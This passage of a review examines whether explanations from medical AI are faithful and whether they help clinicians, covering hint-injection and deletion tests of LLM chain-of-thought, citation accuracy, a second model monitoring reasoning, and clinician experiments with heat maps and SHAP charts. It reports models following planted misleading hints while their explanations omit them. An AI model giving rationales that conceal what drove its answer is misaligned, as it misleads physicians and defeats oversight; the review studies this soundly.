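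The crew had based their impression on the same fever and low oxygen, so the model in effect counted those findings twice. Without the crew's guess, its estimate would have been slightly below our physician's 40%. Seeing the model's 60%, she might raise her own estimate, and she could check every word of the rationale without finding a mistake.

The developer's experiment is the usual test of faithfulness in reverse. Researchers normally add the line:

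1. They give the model a question and record its answer.
2. They add a hint or alter one clinical fact, and run the model again.
3. They check whether the answer has changed, and whether it has moved to the one the hint supports.
4. They read the explanation to see whether it mentions the hint or the altered fact.

If the hint changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because an explanation that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else.

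### Findings outside medicine

Turpin and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes their finding that a model's chain of thought could rationalise an answer that came from a superficial cue in the prompt. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put errors into them, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

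Companies have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. These models mention hints more often than older models do, but not reliably. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite a 2025 study from Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which the rate of mentioning hints was often below 20%.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests too, but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning, which companies withhold, may be more faithful than its visible output.

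### Wrong hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a question set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to explain their reasoning in two to four sentences before answering. The researchers added a false hint to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".

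| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A model trained to follow instructions might treat such a hint as an instruction, so these figures probably exaggerate how easily a stray remark in a patient's notes would mislead it. The explanations were still at fault, because they gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had supplied. The search for mentions of the hint used fixed phrases and may have missed subtler wording.

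Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. But a physician who read that the answer relied on a hint could discount that answer, which she could not do with the other two models.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, placing the correct answer to every example question in position B. This had almost no effect on the models' answers. But Turpin and colleagues had found that this kind of cue influenced earlier models, so results on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

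Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a much larger test, with 8,627 medical questions. They added a misleading sentence to each question, either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. The assertion misled all three models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the assertion. For DeepSeek's R1-14B, a much smaller model, the figures were 63% and 73%.

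The assertion's apparent source also mattered. It raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it appeared to come from an authority, but by only 4 points when it appeared to come from the patient. Our ambulance crew's impression might therefore influence a model much more than the same words from the patient.

For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the response shown to the user mentioned the misleading sentence. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

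| Model | Misleading sentence | Responses that did not mention it | Of these, share with the wrong answer it supported | Silent and wrong, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Fabricated claim | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| R1-14B | Bare assertion | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fabricated claim | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fabricated claim | 52% | 2% | 1% |
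| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 87% | 61% | 53% |

When a response left out the fabricated claim, the model had usually ignored it, so the omission was harmless. But the model had usually followed the assertion in responses that left it out. Physicians would find it hard to tell these cases apart, because both would look like an ordinary medical argument with nothing obviously missing.

The chains of thought mentioned the misleading sentence much more often than the responses did. The public chains of thought from R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b omitted it only 2% to 19% of the time. A clinician who read only the response would therefore often miss information that was in the chain of thought.

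A hospital might have a second program read the chain of thought instead. Linzmayer and Elhadad tried this with a small model, set to wrongly flag only 5% of clean answers. It caught 78% of the misled answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, but at most 32% when it read any model's final response. The small model had instructions on what to look for, which the researchers had written after studying the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases. A hospital that buys a model with a hidden chain of thought cannot use this safeguard.

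### Deleted and altered findings

Researchers can also delete a finding that the model has cited and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues deleted the passages that their three models had quoted as reasons, one at a time, and roughly one in ten deletions changed the answer.

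These figures are weaker evidence against the explanations than the hint tests are, because deleting one finding at a time cannot show whether a stated reason played no part or the other reasons were enough without it. A physician who diagnosed pneumonia from fever, low oxygen and a shadow on the X-ray would probably make the same diagnosis without the fever, even though the fever was one of her reasons.

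Bolla and colleagues describe what they call the correctness paradox. Deleting a cited concept from the question changed the model's answer for 21% of the concepts cited for correct answers and 40% of those cited for incorrect ones. They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. Another possible explanation is that easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, so losing one matters less. Deletions also changed the answer more often on questions that models answered less consistently when the researchers simply repeated them, so some of those changes may have been due to chance.

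Afolabi and colleagues make the stronger claim that deleting the models' reasons improved answers more often than it harmed them. Their figures for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. Deletions corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of right ones, but the model started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. On average, a deletion would therefore correct about 2.5 answers and spoil 4.6, which fits the reported fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%.

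Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered facts instead of deleting them. They made 10,615 changes across 11 open models, reversing the severity of a condition, changing a finding from present to absent, or altering the patient's age or sex. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

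In 72.9% of cases, the chain of thought didn't mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. The written reasoning is harder to defend, since a careful physician would at least note that a fever had disappeared. A model might have considered the new fact without writing it down, but then the text is a poor record of what it considered.

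The figures also imply that in about 17% of cases the answer changed but the reasoning never mentioned the altered fact. These cases are more worrying for a physician, who would have no way of seeing that the alteration had changed the advice. The 11 models were fairly small and their rates varied widely, so the percentages may not apply to a leading commercial model.

Xu and colleagues then damaged the chains of thought by cutting them short, removing steps or changing key words. Across 14 models, including three commercial ones, the median effect on accuracy was about zero. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did.

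Reasoning can also drive a model's answer while misdescribing where that answer came from. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each chain at various points, pasted the first part under the original question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish. With enough of the old reasoning in place, the model usually gave the same wrong answer, so the reasoning passed on the influence of a sentence it never mentioned. When the misleading sentence was a fabricated claim, the wrong answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning, compared with nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The later shift may only reflect models' tendency to settle on an answer near the end.

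For our patient, the ambulance crew's impression would have influenced which findings the model discussed. The rationale might discuss the shadow at the right base at length and leave out his normal heart rate. Each sentence would be true, but the selection of findings would still favour pneumonia.

### Whether cited sources support the statements

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. Links to medical sources are an apparent safeguard because physicians can open them, but a list of references often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably.

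SourceCheckup, a testing program from Stanford University, generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into separate statements, and uses a language model to check whether the sources support each one. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early version of the study, GPT-4 agreed with doctors on these checks 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, that was higher than the rate at which the doctors agreed with one another. The project tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, with more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, and found that most had difficulty producing relevant sources.

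In the full study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models had significant limitations in providing trustworthy references. A working link did not guarantee that the source supported everything in the answer, even when the model had searched for documents before writing.

A later test shows that a cited source may not even exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The true share of useful citations could be lower, because an accurate reference may still be irrelevant, and the study therefore calls its figure an upper limit on the citations' reliability. But the share could also be higher, because the study counted small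 typing errors as failures, and a reader can often find the right paper despite them.

Good citations wouldn't make a rationale faithful. Even if our patient's rationale cited a genuine guideline on pneumonia, the ambulance crew's impression would still account for 25 of the 60 points.

### Deference to displayed reasoning

Lack and colleagues, who include McCradden, think that displayed reasoning can do harm even when the diagnosis is right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

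1. A chain of thought uses phrases such as "I initially assume" and "upon reconsidering", so the software seems to think like a person.
2. People hand over difficult judgements only to something that seems able to judge, and the apparent thinking makes the software a candidate.
3. Many people also believe that machines are more objective than humans and that AI outperforms clinicians.
4. Together, these beliefs lead a user to let the system's reasons replace her own weighing of the evidence, when they should only add to it.

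They accept that seeming human is not enough to earn a model people's trust, since we would never ask most people to calculate a drug dose. They attribute the trust mostly to a belief that the model has superior ability. As an example, they quote a participant in an earlier study who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and said that "the model must know something I don't".

They conclude that people should avoid asking models for reasons, and that training in the use of AI should warn against it. They consider even a faithful explanation insufficient, because a physician might read an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong diagnosis and still accept the diagnosis. Like the defenders of opaque systems, they would rather rely on clinical studies of whether a system helps patients.

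The argument is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support it. Lack and colleagues describe much of the evidence on general use as anecdotal, and they treat deference as dependent on the user and the task. They cite an experiment in which experienced physicians were better than laypeople at resisting wrong advice that came with explanations. They also do not show that a bare "60%" would make physicians defer less. A physician who believes that machines are more objective might defer to the number anyway, and would have even less to question.

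A defender of written rationales can reply that a physician doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer, because she can treat the rationale as an argument and check its claims against the patient's record and the medical literature. If the fever, the low oxygen and the shadow are real, they are reasons to suspect pneumonia no matter what produced the 60%. She can then give those reasons as her own, which is most of what the argument from responsibility requires. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning which doesn't determine a model's answer may still help a reader check it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described already checking output by rereading it, asking the model further questions and looking up its references.

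This reply works for false statements. If the rationale mentioned a three-week cough and the patient had been ill for two days, the physician could spot the error in seconds. But checking the statements in a rationale does not reveal omissions. Nor does it show her whether the 60% should change her own 40%, because that depends on what actually produced the 60%.

Checking also takes time, and doctors may not do it. In *Evolving Consultation*, ophthalmologists answered questions with help from ChatGPT-4o. Their answers became more coherent and comprehensive, but even with experts in charge, 44% of the references were fabricated, compared with 5% in the answers ChatGPT-4o wrote alone. The study did not test this difference statistically, and one possible reason for it is that the doctors replaced sound textbook references with journal citations from the model.

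Developers could deal with some omissions by running the deletion test for each patient, just as they could erase the lettering from each X-ray. The software would find any diagnosis someone else had written in the notes, remove it, run the model again and display the result: "Without the ambulance crew's impression, 35%." Our physician could use that figure without reading a chain of thought. Each item removed would require an extra run and, as with the X-rays, the software would miss any influence nobody had thought to test for.

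## Controlled experiments with heat maps, marked regions and similar cases

Technical tests can show whether an explanation is faithful to a model, but not what clinicians do when they see it. To learn this, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers and vary what appears beside the AI's advice. Many of these experiments use medical images, and the explanation is a heat map, a box around part of the image or a similar case.

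### What an experiment has to compare

Some researchers compare clinicians who get explained advice with clinicians who get no advice. This comparison can't show whether the explanation helped, because the advice alone might have produced the same improvement. A sound experiment therefore needs a group that gets the same advice without the explanation. It also has to include some wrong advice, since catching errors is one of the main reasons for requiring explanations. Researchers then have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

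Suppose researchers tested a heat map for the software that reads our 71-year-old's X-ray. The invented figures below show how often physicians reached the correct diagnosis.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without heat map | 90% | 40% |
| With heat map | 96% | 26% |

If the advice was right in 70% of the test cases, both groups would diagnose 75% of all cases correctly, and the heat map would seem to have no effect. If the advice was right in 90% of cases, the group with heat maps would diagnose 89% correctly and the other group 85%. If the researchers used only correct advice, the gap would grow to six percentage points. Yet in all three experiments the heat map has the same effect on physicians, who follow the advice more often. Whether that helps patients depends on how often the advice is right, as the break-even condition for accuracy implies.

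Researchers must also choose between a real model's explanations and ones they make by hand. Handmade explanations are easier to control but probably better than what most software would produce, so experiments that use them show what a good explanation could do.

### Accurate and biased models in respiratory failure

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

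Each clinician saw six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Some came from an accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased to make systematic errors. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps and 231 to see them without, The Hospitalist reports. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with no AI, based on figures from Healthcare Dive.

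| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.0 points |

The heat maps added 1.5 points when the model was accurate and recovered 2.3 points when it was biased. The recovery was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance. According to MedPath's *measuring impact ai diagnosis hospitalized patients*, a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers had expected heat maps to restore part of the accuracy lost to the biased models. Even if real, the recovery was only about a fifth of that loss.

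Still, both differences favour the heat maps. If the heat maps had only made clinicians more compliant, the results for the biased models should have got worse. Taking the figures at face value, a hospital without heat maps would gain from the AI as long as less than about 20% of its predictions came from biased models, and heat maps would raise that limit to about 33%. But most of that increase depends on a difference that could be zero, and a hospital would do much better to find the biased model before using it.

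In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. This seems a likely reason for the small effect. A physician who sees colour outside the lungs has to recognise it as a warning about the model and then distrust a prediction that may otherwise look reasonable.

These figures are broken down by whether the model was accurate or biased, not by whether each prediction was right. An accurate model still makes some mistakes, and the 4.4 points don't show whether heat maps helped clinicians notice them.

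### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

Prinster and colleagues (2024) asked whether the form of an explanation matters. They recruited 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, looking first at the image and then at advice described as coming from an AI assistant. The advice was correct for six and wrong for two.

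Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The table shows how often the physicians reached the correct diagnosis.

| | Box on the X-ray | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

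When the advice was correct, physicians did clearly better with boxes. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong, whichever explanation the physician saw. The small difference between the two explanations could easily be due to chance, because the experiment included relatively little wrong advice. Physicians also spent less time on advice with a box, about 19 seconds compared with 23.

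*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as evidence that the form of an explanation influences clinicians mostly without their noticing. Physicians followed advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. But Prinster and colleagues found no evidence that physicians considered advice with boxes more useful or that boxes made them more confident in their own diagnoses, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

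A box may have helped mainly by showing physicians where to look. With correct advice, one of the biggest differences was for a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed when shown a box and 46% when shown a comparison image. A typical picture of a broken rib does little to help a physician find the break in a particular patient. Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand, so the boxes for correct advice were in the right place. Heat maps from real models often mark the wrong place, as the comparisons with radiologists' markings showed.

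Because no group in the experiment saw the advice without an explanation, we can't tell whether the boxes made physicians more accurate, the comparison images made them less accurate, or both.

### Experiments that used only correct advice

Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians correct advice about X-rays, either with or without an annotation on the image. Physicians made better diagnoses with annotated advice. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary, less experienced clinicians benefited most, and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. This makes sense if an annotation mainly helps a reader find something, since a radiologist is more likely to have found it already. But because all the advice was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether a badly placed annotation would also mislead non-specialists the most.

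In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) also used only correct advice. They recruited 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely: 48 physicians, 13 nurse practitioners and 60 physician assistants. Each assessed eight patients from a short description and a smartphone photograph of the throat. Half of the patients had strep throat, a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics.

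For the first four patients, everyone used the Centor score, a standard checklist based on age, fever, cough, swollen glands and the appearance of the tonsils. For the other four, they got an AI prediction with one of three displays. One group saw the AI's accuracy in tests. Another saw a bar chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and the appearance of the tongue had contributed to the prediction. The third saw four earlier cases, two that resembled the patient and two with the opposite diagnosis. The researchers had made up the predictions and displays by hand.

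| Support | Strep cases identified | Other cases correctly called negative | Negative cases sent for a test | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 30% | 4.95 |
| AI with test accuracy | 62% | 77% | 45% | 4.65 |
| AI with bar chart | 60% | 65% | 51% | 4.62 |
| AI with earlier cases | 62% | 90% | 40% | 4.82 |

The jump from 10% to about 60% is weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because the AI labelled each patient positive or negative, while the Centor score gave even the patients with strep only an 11% to 17% probability of having it. A clinician who took that figure literally would have called all of those patients negative.

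The group that saw the AI's test accuracy is the closest to a control group, because it got information about the system but no reasons for the individual prediction. It identified as many strep cases as the groups that got reasons. The group shown earlier cases was the best at recognising patients without strep, but its lead over the group shown the bar chart was the only significant difference between the AI displays.

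Gomez and colleagues also report how often clinicians agreed with the advice, but this is the same as how often they got the diagnosis right, because the advice was always correct. If the AI had been wrong about some patients, the display with the highest agreement might have caused the most mistakes.

### A heat map added after the advice

Researchers can also isolate the effect of an explanation by adding it as a separate step. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without help, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heat map. The heat map came from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps for several slightly altered copies of an image.

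The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. The first increase was significant, but the second was not. Of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the explanation, 31% were for the worse.

These figures suggest that the heat maps rarely changed anyone's mind. If every neurosurgeon graded every scan, there were 875 decisions at each step, and an increase of 0.8 points is about seven more correct decisions. With 69% of changes for the better and 31% for the worse, about 18 changes would be enough to produce that increase. The order of the steps should also have favoured the heat map, because it gave the neurosurgeons another chance to reconsider, so the lack of a clear gain is fairly convincing.

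Chanda and colleagues (2024) used a similar sequence in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They asked 116 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI system, and then with explanations added. The explanations marked regions of the image and named the features that dermatologists themselves look for. Adding them increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not significantly improve accuracy.

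In a follow-up, the group tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they judged 16 images. Accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI advice alone. The dermatologists' eyes stopped on more points when they disagreed with the system or when the mole was complex, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. Explanations in a specialist's own terms may therefore help a little, but the two experiments' results differed on whether they improve accuracy.

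### Transparent assistance with sleep recordings

One of the smallest experiments produced the result most favourable to explanations. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. The scorers worked without AI, with opaque AI suggestions and with transparent ones. They either saw the suggestions from the start or used them afterwards to check their own work.

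When scorers used the AI as a check, they marked individual arousals about 30% better with transparent assistance than with opaque assistance. Transparent assistance took longer, and using the AI as a check took longer than having its suggestions from the start, which most scorers preferred. Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

In the recording for the transparent check, 133 of the AI's 331 suggestions (40%) did not match the reference scoring, so a useful explanation had many chances to help scorers catch errors.

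But the two checks used different recordings, which makes the comparison less secure. The AI found 95% of the true arousals in the recording for the transparent check and 85% in the recording for the opaque check, so a scorer who only deleted false suggestions could get a better result in the transparent check. Kraft and colleagues adjusted for the AI's overall score on each recording, but that score was nearly the same for both, so the adjustment would not remove this advantage. The transparent check also came after the opaque one, when scorers had more practice. Finally, Kraft and colleagues measured performance against the reference that the AI had learned from, so scorers who became more like the AI would tend to score better.

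It is also unclear which part of the display helped. Transparent assistance added the AI's confidence over time, the threshold for making a suggestion, the most likely starting point of each arousal, and feature attributions for individual suggestions and for the model as a whole. Scorers might have improved by reading the confidence curve and ignoring the attributions.

The attributions might even have been a reason for suspicion. They ranked abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing as the most important signals, although the guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The model may have relied on breathing, or the attribution method may have produced an artefact, which the researchers acknowledge is possible for some signals.

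### The 2026 review of imaging studies

Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured trust directly, and 24 of these (73%) reported an increase. Of the 34 that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 (68%) reported an improvement. Six of the others had mixed results, four found no effect and one found that decisions got worse.

The 68% is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because the review allowed studies to compare explained advice either with unexplained advice or with no AI. One of its examples of improvement is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the prediction rather than the heat map. Any other improvement measured against no AI is also evidence for AI advice, but not necessarily for explanations.

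*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review that also covers other kinds of data, is less favourable. It reports that explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

Most of the imaging studies were also weak. The median number of clinicians was 10, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight of the 51 studies to be at low risk of bias. They automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk.

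As the review describes them, none of the eight better studies showed that an explanation made clinicians more accurate than the same advice without one. Several measured only opinions or understanding. The neurosurgeons' experiment found no significant gain from the heat map. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with displays ranging from a simple confidence score to maps of the tumour, and their accuracy fell as the detail increased.

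The largest of the eight studies compared heat maps with counterfactual images. Participants preferred the counterfactual images and said they understood and trusted them more. But the 118 participants were not medical experts, and these ratings are not evidence of better diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues rely heavily on this study when they call example-based explanations more promising than heat maps.

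Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both successes came from designs intended to make clinicians deliberate, not from ordinary heat maps.

### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

Researchers often measure trust by asking clinicians about it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes one survey of pathologists in which 70% agreed that explanations of pathology images had increased their trust. Their agreement doesn't show whether the AI deserved more trust.

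Appropriate reliance requires trust to rise when the advice is right and fall when it is wrong, and an average over both cases can't show whether it did. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain incorrect advice. A tally of studies that found more trust would count these as failures, although lower trust was the appropriate response.

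Trust is also a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments that measured both. The dermatologists in the first melanoma study trusted advice more when it was explained but were not significantly more accurate. The clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate with more detailed explanations, while their trust stayed about the same. In the strep throat experiment, clinicians trusted two of the AI displays less than the Centor score but made better diagnoses with those displays.

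The lower trust in that experiment may have been sensible. The clinicians had never used the AI before and often responded by ordering a test. Some of these tests were unnecessary because the AI was always right, but the same caution would have caught some mistakes if the AI had sometimes been wrong.

More trust can still improve care if, as Hatherley and colleagues feared, clinicians would otherwise ignore an accurate system. But the hospital needs evidence that the system is accurate before trying to increase clinicians' trust in it.

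### Expertise and the type of explanation

Where researchers separated the effects of the advice and the explanation, the advice usually mattered more. The neurosurgeons gained 5.2 points from the prediction and 0.8 from the heat map. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study gained 2.9 points from an accurate model and another 1.5 from its heat maps.

They also agree that ordinary visual explanations protect poorly against wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numbers, did not make them rely less on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the failure was not due to a poor heat map method. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

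An explanation may still expose only some errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about AI that works out how far a cancer has spread. One display let readers check whether the AI had identified lesions correctly, but not how it had used them to assign a stage. A box drawn on a scan can help a radiologist notice that the AI has mistaken a rib for a tumour, but it won't help if the AI has found the tumour and misjudged what it means.

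Studies differ on whether explanations help specialists or non-specialists more. Gaube and colleagues found that non-specialists gained most from annotations. In an experiment with 16 readers by Ud Din and colleagues, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited in particular. The type of explanation could account for this difference. An annotation shows a non-specialist where a finding is, which a specialist may not need. A reader using a similar case needs expertise to judge which resemblances matter.

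Prinster and colleagues' results are more complicated. When the AI's advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if its stated confidence was low, while other physicians did so only if it was high. This suggests that expertise alone won't predict who benefits. One speculative explanation is that radiologists doubted low-confidence advice until they could see which region the AI had marked, while the other physicians relied on a box only if the stated confidence was high.

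Similar cases did well in some experiments and badly in others, so the type of explanation doesn't fully account for the results either. The difference may possibly depend on whether clinicians saw only evidence that supported the advice. Prinster and colleagues showed physicians a single supporting image. The strep throat display also included patients with the opposite diagnosis, and clinicians did better with it than with the bar chart. Another experiment in the review presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and its 10 participants became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the advice.

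Clinicians may plausibly think harder when they see evidence on both sides, but there is little support for this. The experiment with evidence for and against had only 10 participants, and the strep throat experiment included no wrong advice. Prinster and colleagues included wrong advice and tested specialists and non-specialists with two types of explanation, but no participant saw the advice without an explanation or saw evidence against it.

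## Controlled experiments with factor lists and written explanations

Factor lists and written explanations give clinicians reasons they can compare with what they know about the patient, so they should be better than heat maps at helping clinicians spot bad advice. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. Some studies measured only whether clinicians accepted the advice, and others showed everyone an explanation, so they had no comparison group that saw the same advice without one.

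Two of the main experiments with factor lists also concern treatment. They can show whether an explanation changes how much advice influences decisions, and their findings on this probably apply to diagnosis too. They can't show whether an explanation makes a diagnosis more accurate, because a choice of drug dose, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia, may have several reasonable answers.

### Blood orders with SHAP charts

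*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared three displays: a bare recommendation, the recommendation with a SHAP chart, and the recommendation with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians deciding which blood products to order before an operation, according to Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. The researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour any of them.

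They measured acceptance by "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the physician treating our 71-year-old started at 40%, saw the system's 60% and settled on 55%, her weight of advice would be 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The table gives the averages for the blood orders.

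| | Recommendation alone | With SHAP chart | With SHAP chart and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The clinicians moved furthest when they got a clinical explanation, although the differences among fellows could be due to chance. Nobody saw the clinical explanation without the chart, so we don't know whether the chart added anything to the text.

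A higher weight of advice isn't necessarily better. Our physician should raise her estimate as far as 90%, a weight of 2.5, if the system's evidence was independent of hers, but no further than 60% if it was not. If the advice was wrong, an explanation that raised the weight would do harm but count as a success on this measure.

The clinical explanation may also have worked partly because it was text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on medical students and members of the public, comparing SHAP with a simpler attribution method and charts with text. Participants' apparent preference for the simpler method came mostly from liking text better than charts. Format often mattered more than content, so higher trust may not mean that people have learned something.

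### Unsafe doses for patients with sepsis

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of the advice was unsafe. Nineteen intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room, wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician did an examination and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw recommended doses, presented as an AI's, and could change the original choices. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made them dangerously high or low for two of the six patients.

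The screen showed four explanations at once: the five most important inputs, the three past cases that had influenced the system most, the predicted change in the risk of death, and a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to tell whether this difference was real.

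The physicians resisted the unsafe advice on the blood pressure drug. Their final doses differed from it by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for safe advice. For fluid, their final doses were about as close to unsafe advice (an average of 155 ml an hour away) as to safe advice (171 ml an hour). These averages don't show how much any physician changed a dose, but they give no sign that the physicians rejected the unsafe fluid doses.

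This experiment can't show that explanations fail to protect physicians from unsafe advice. Each patient's four explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more carefully would have revealed little about which it was. There was also no comparison group that saw the advice without explanations. The experiment does show that self-reports are a poor guide, because physicians' ratings of each explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

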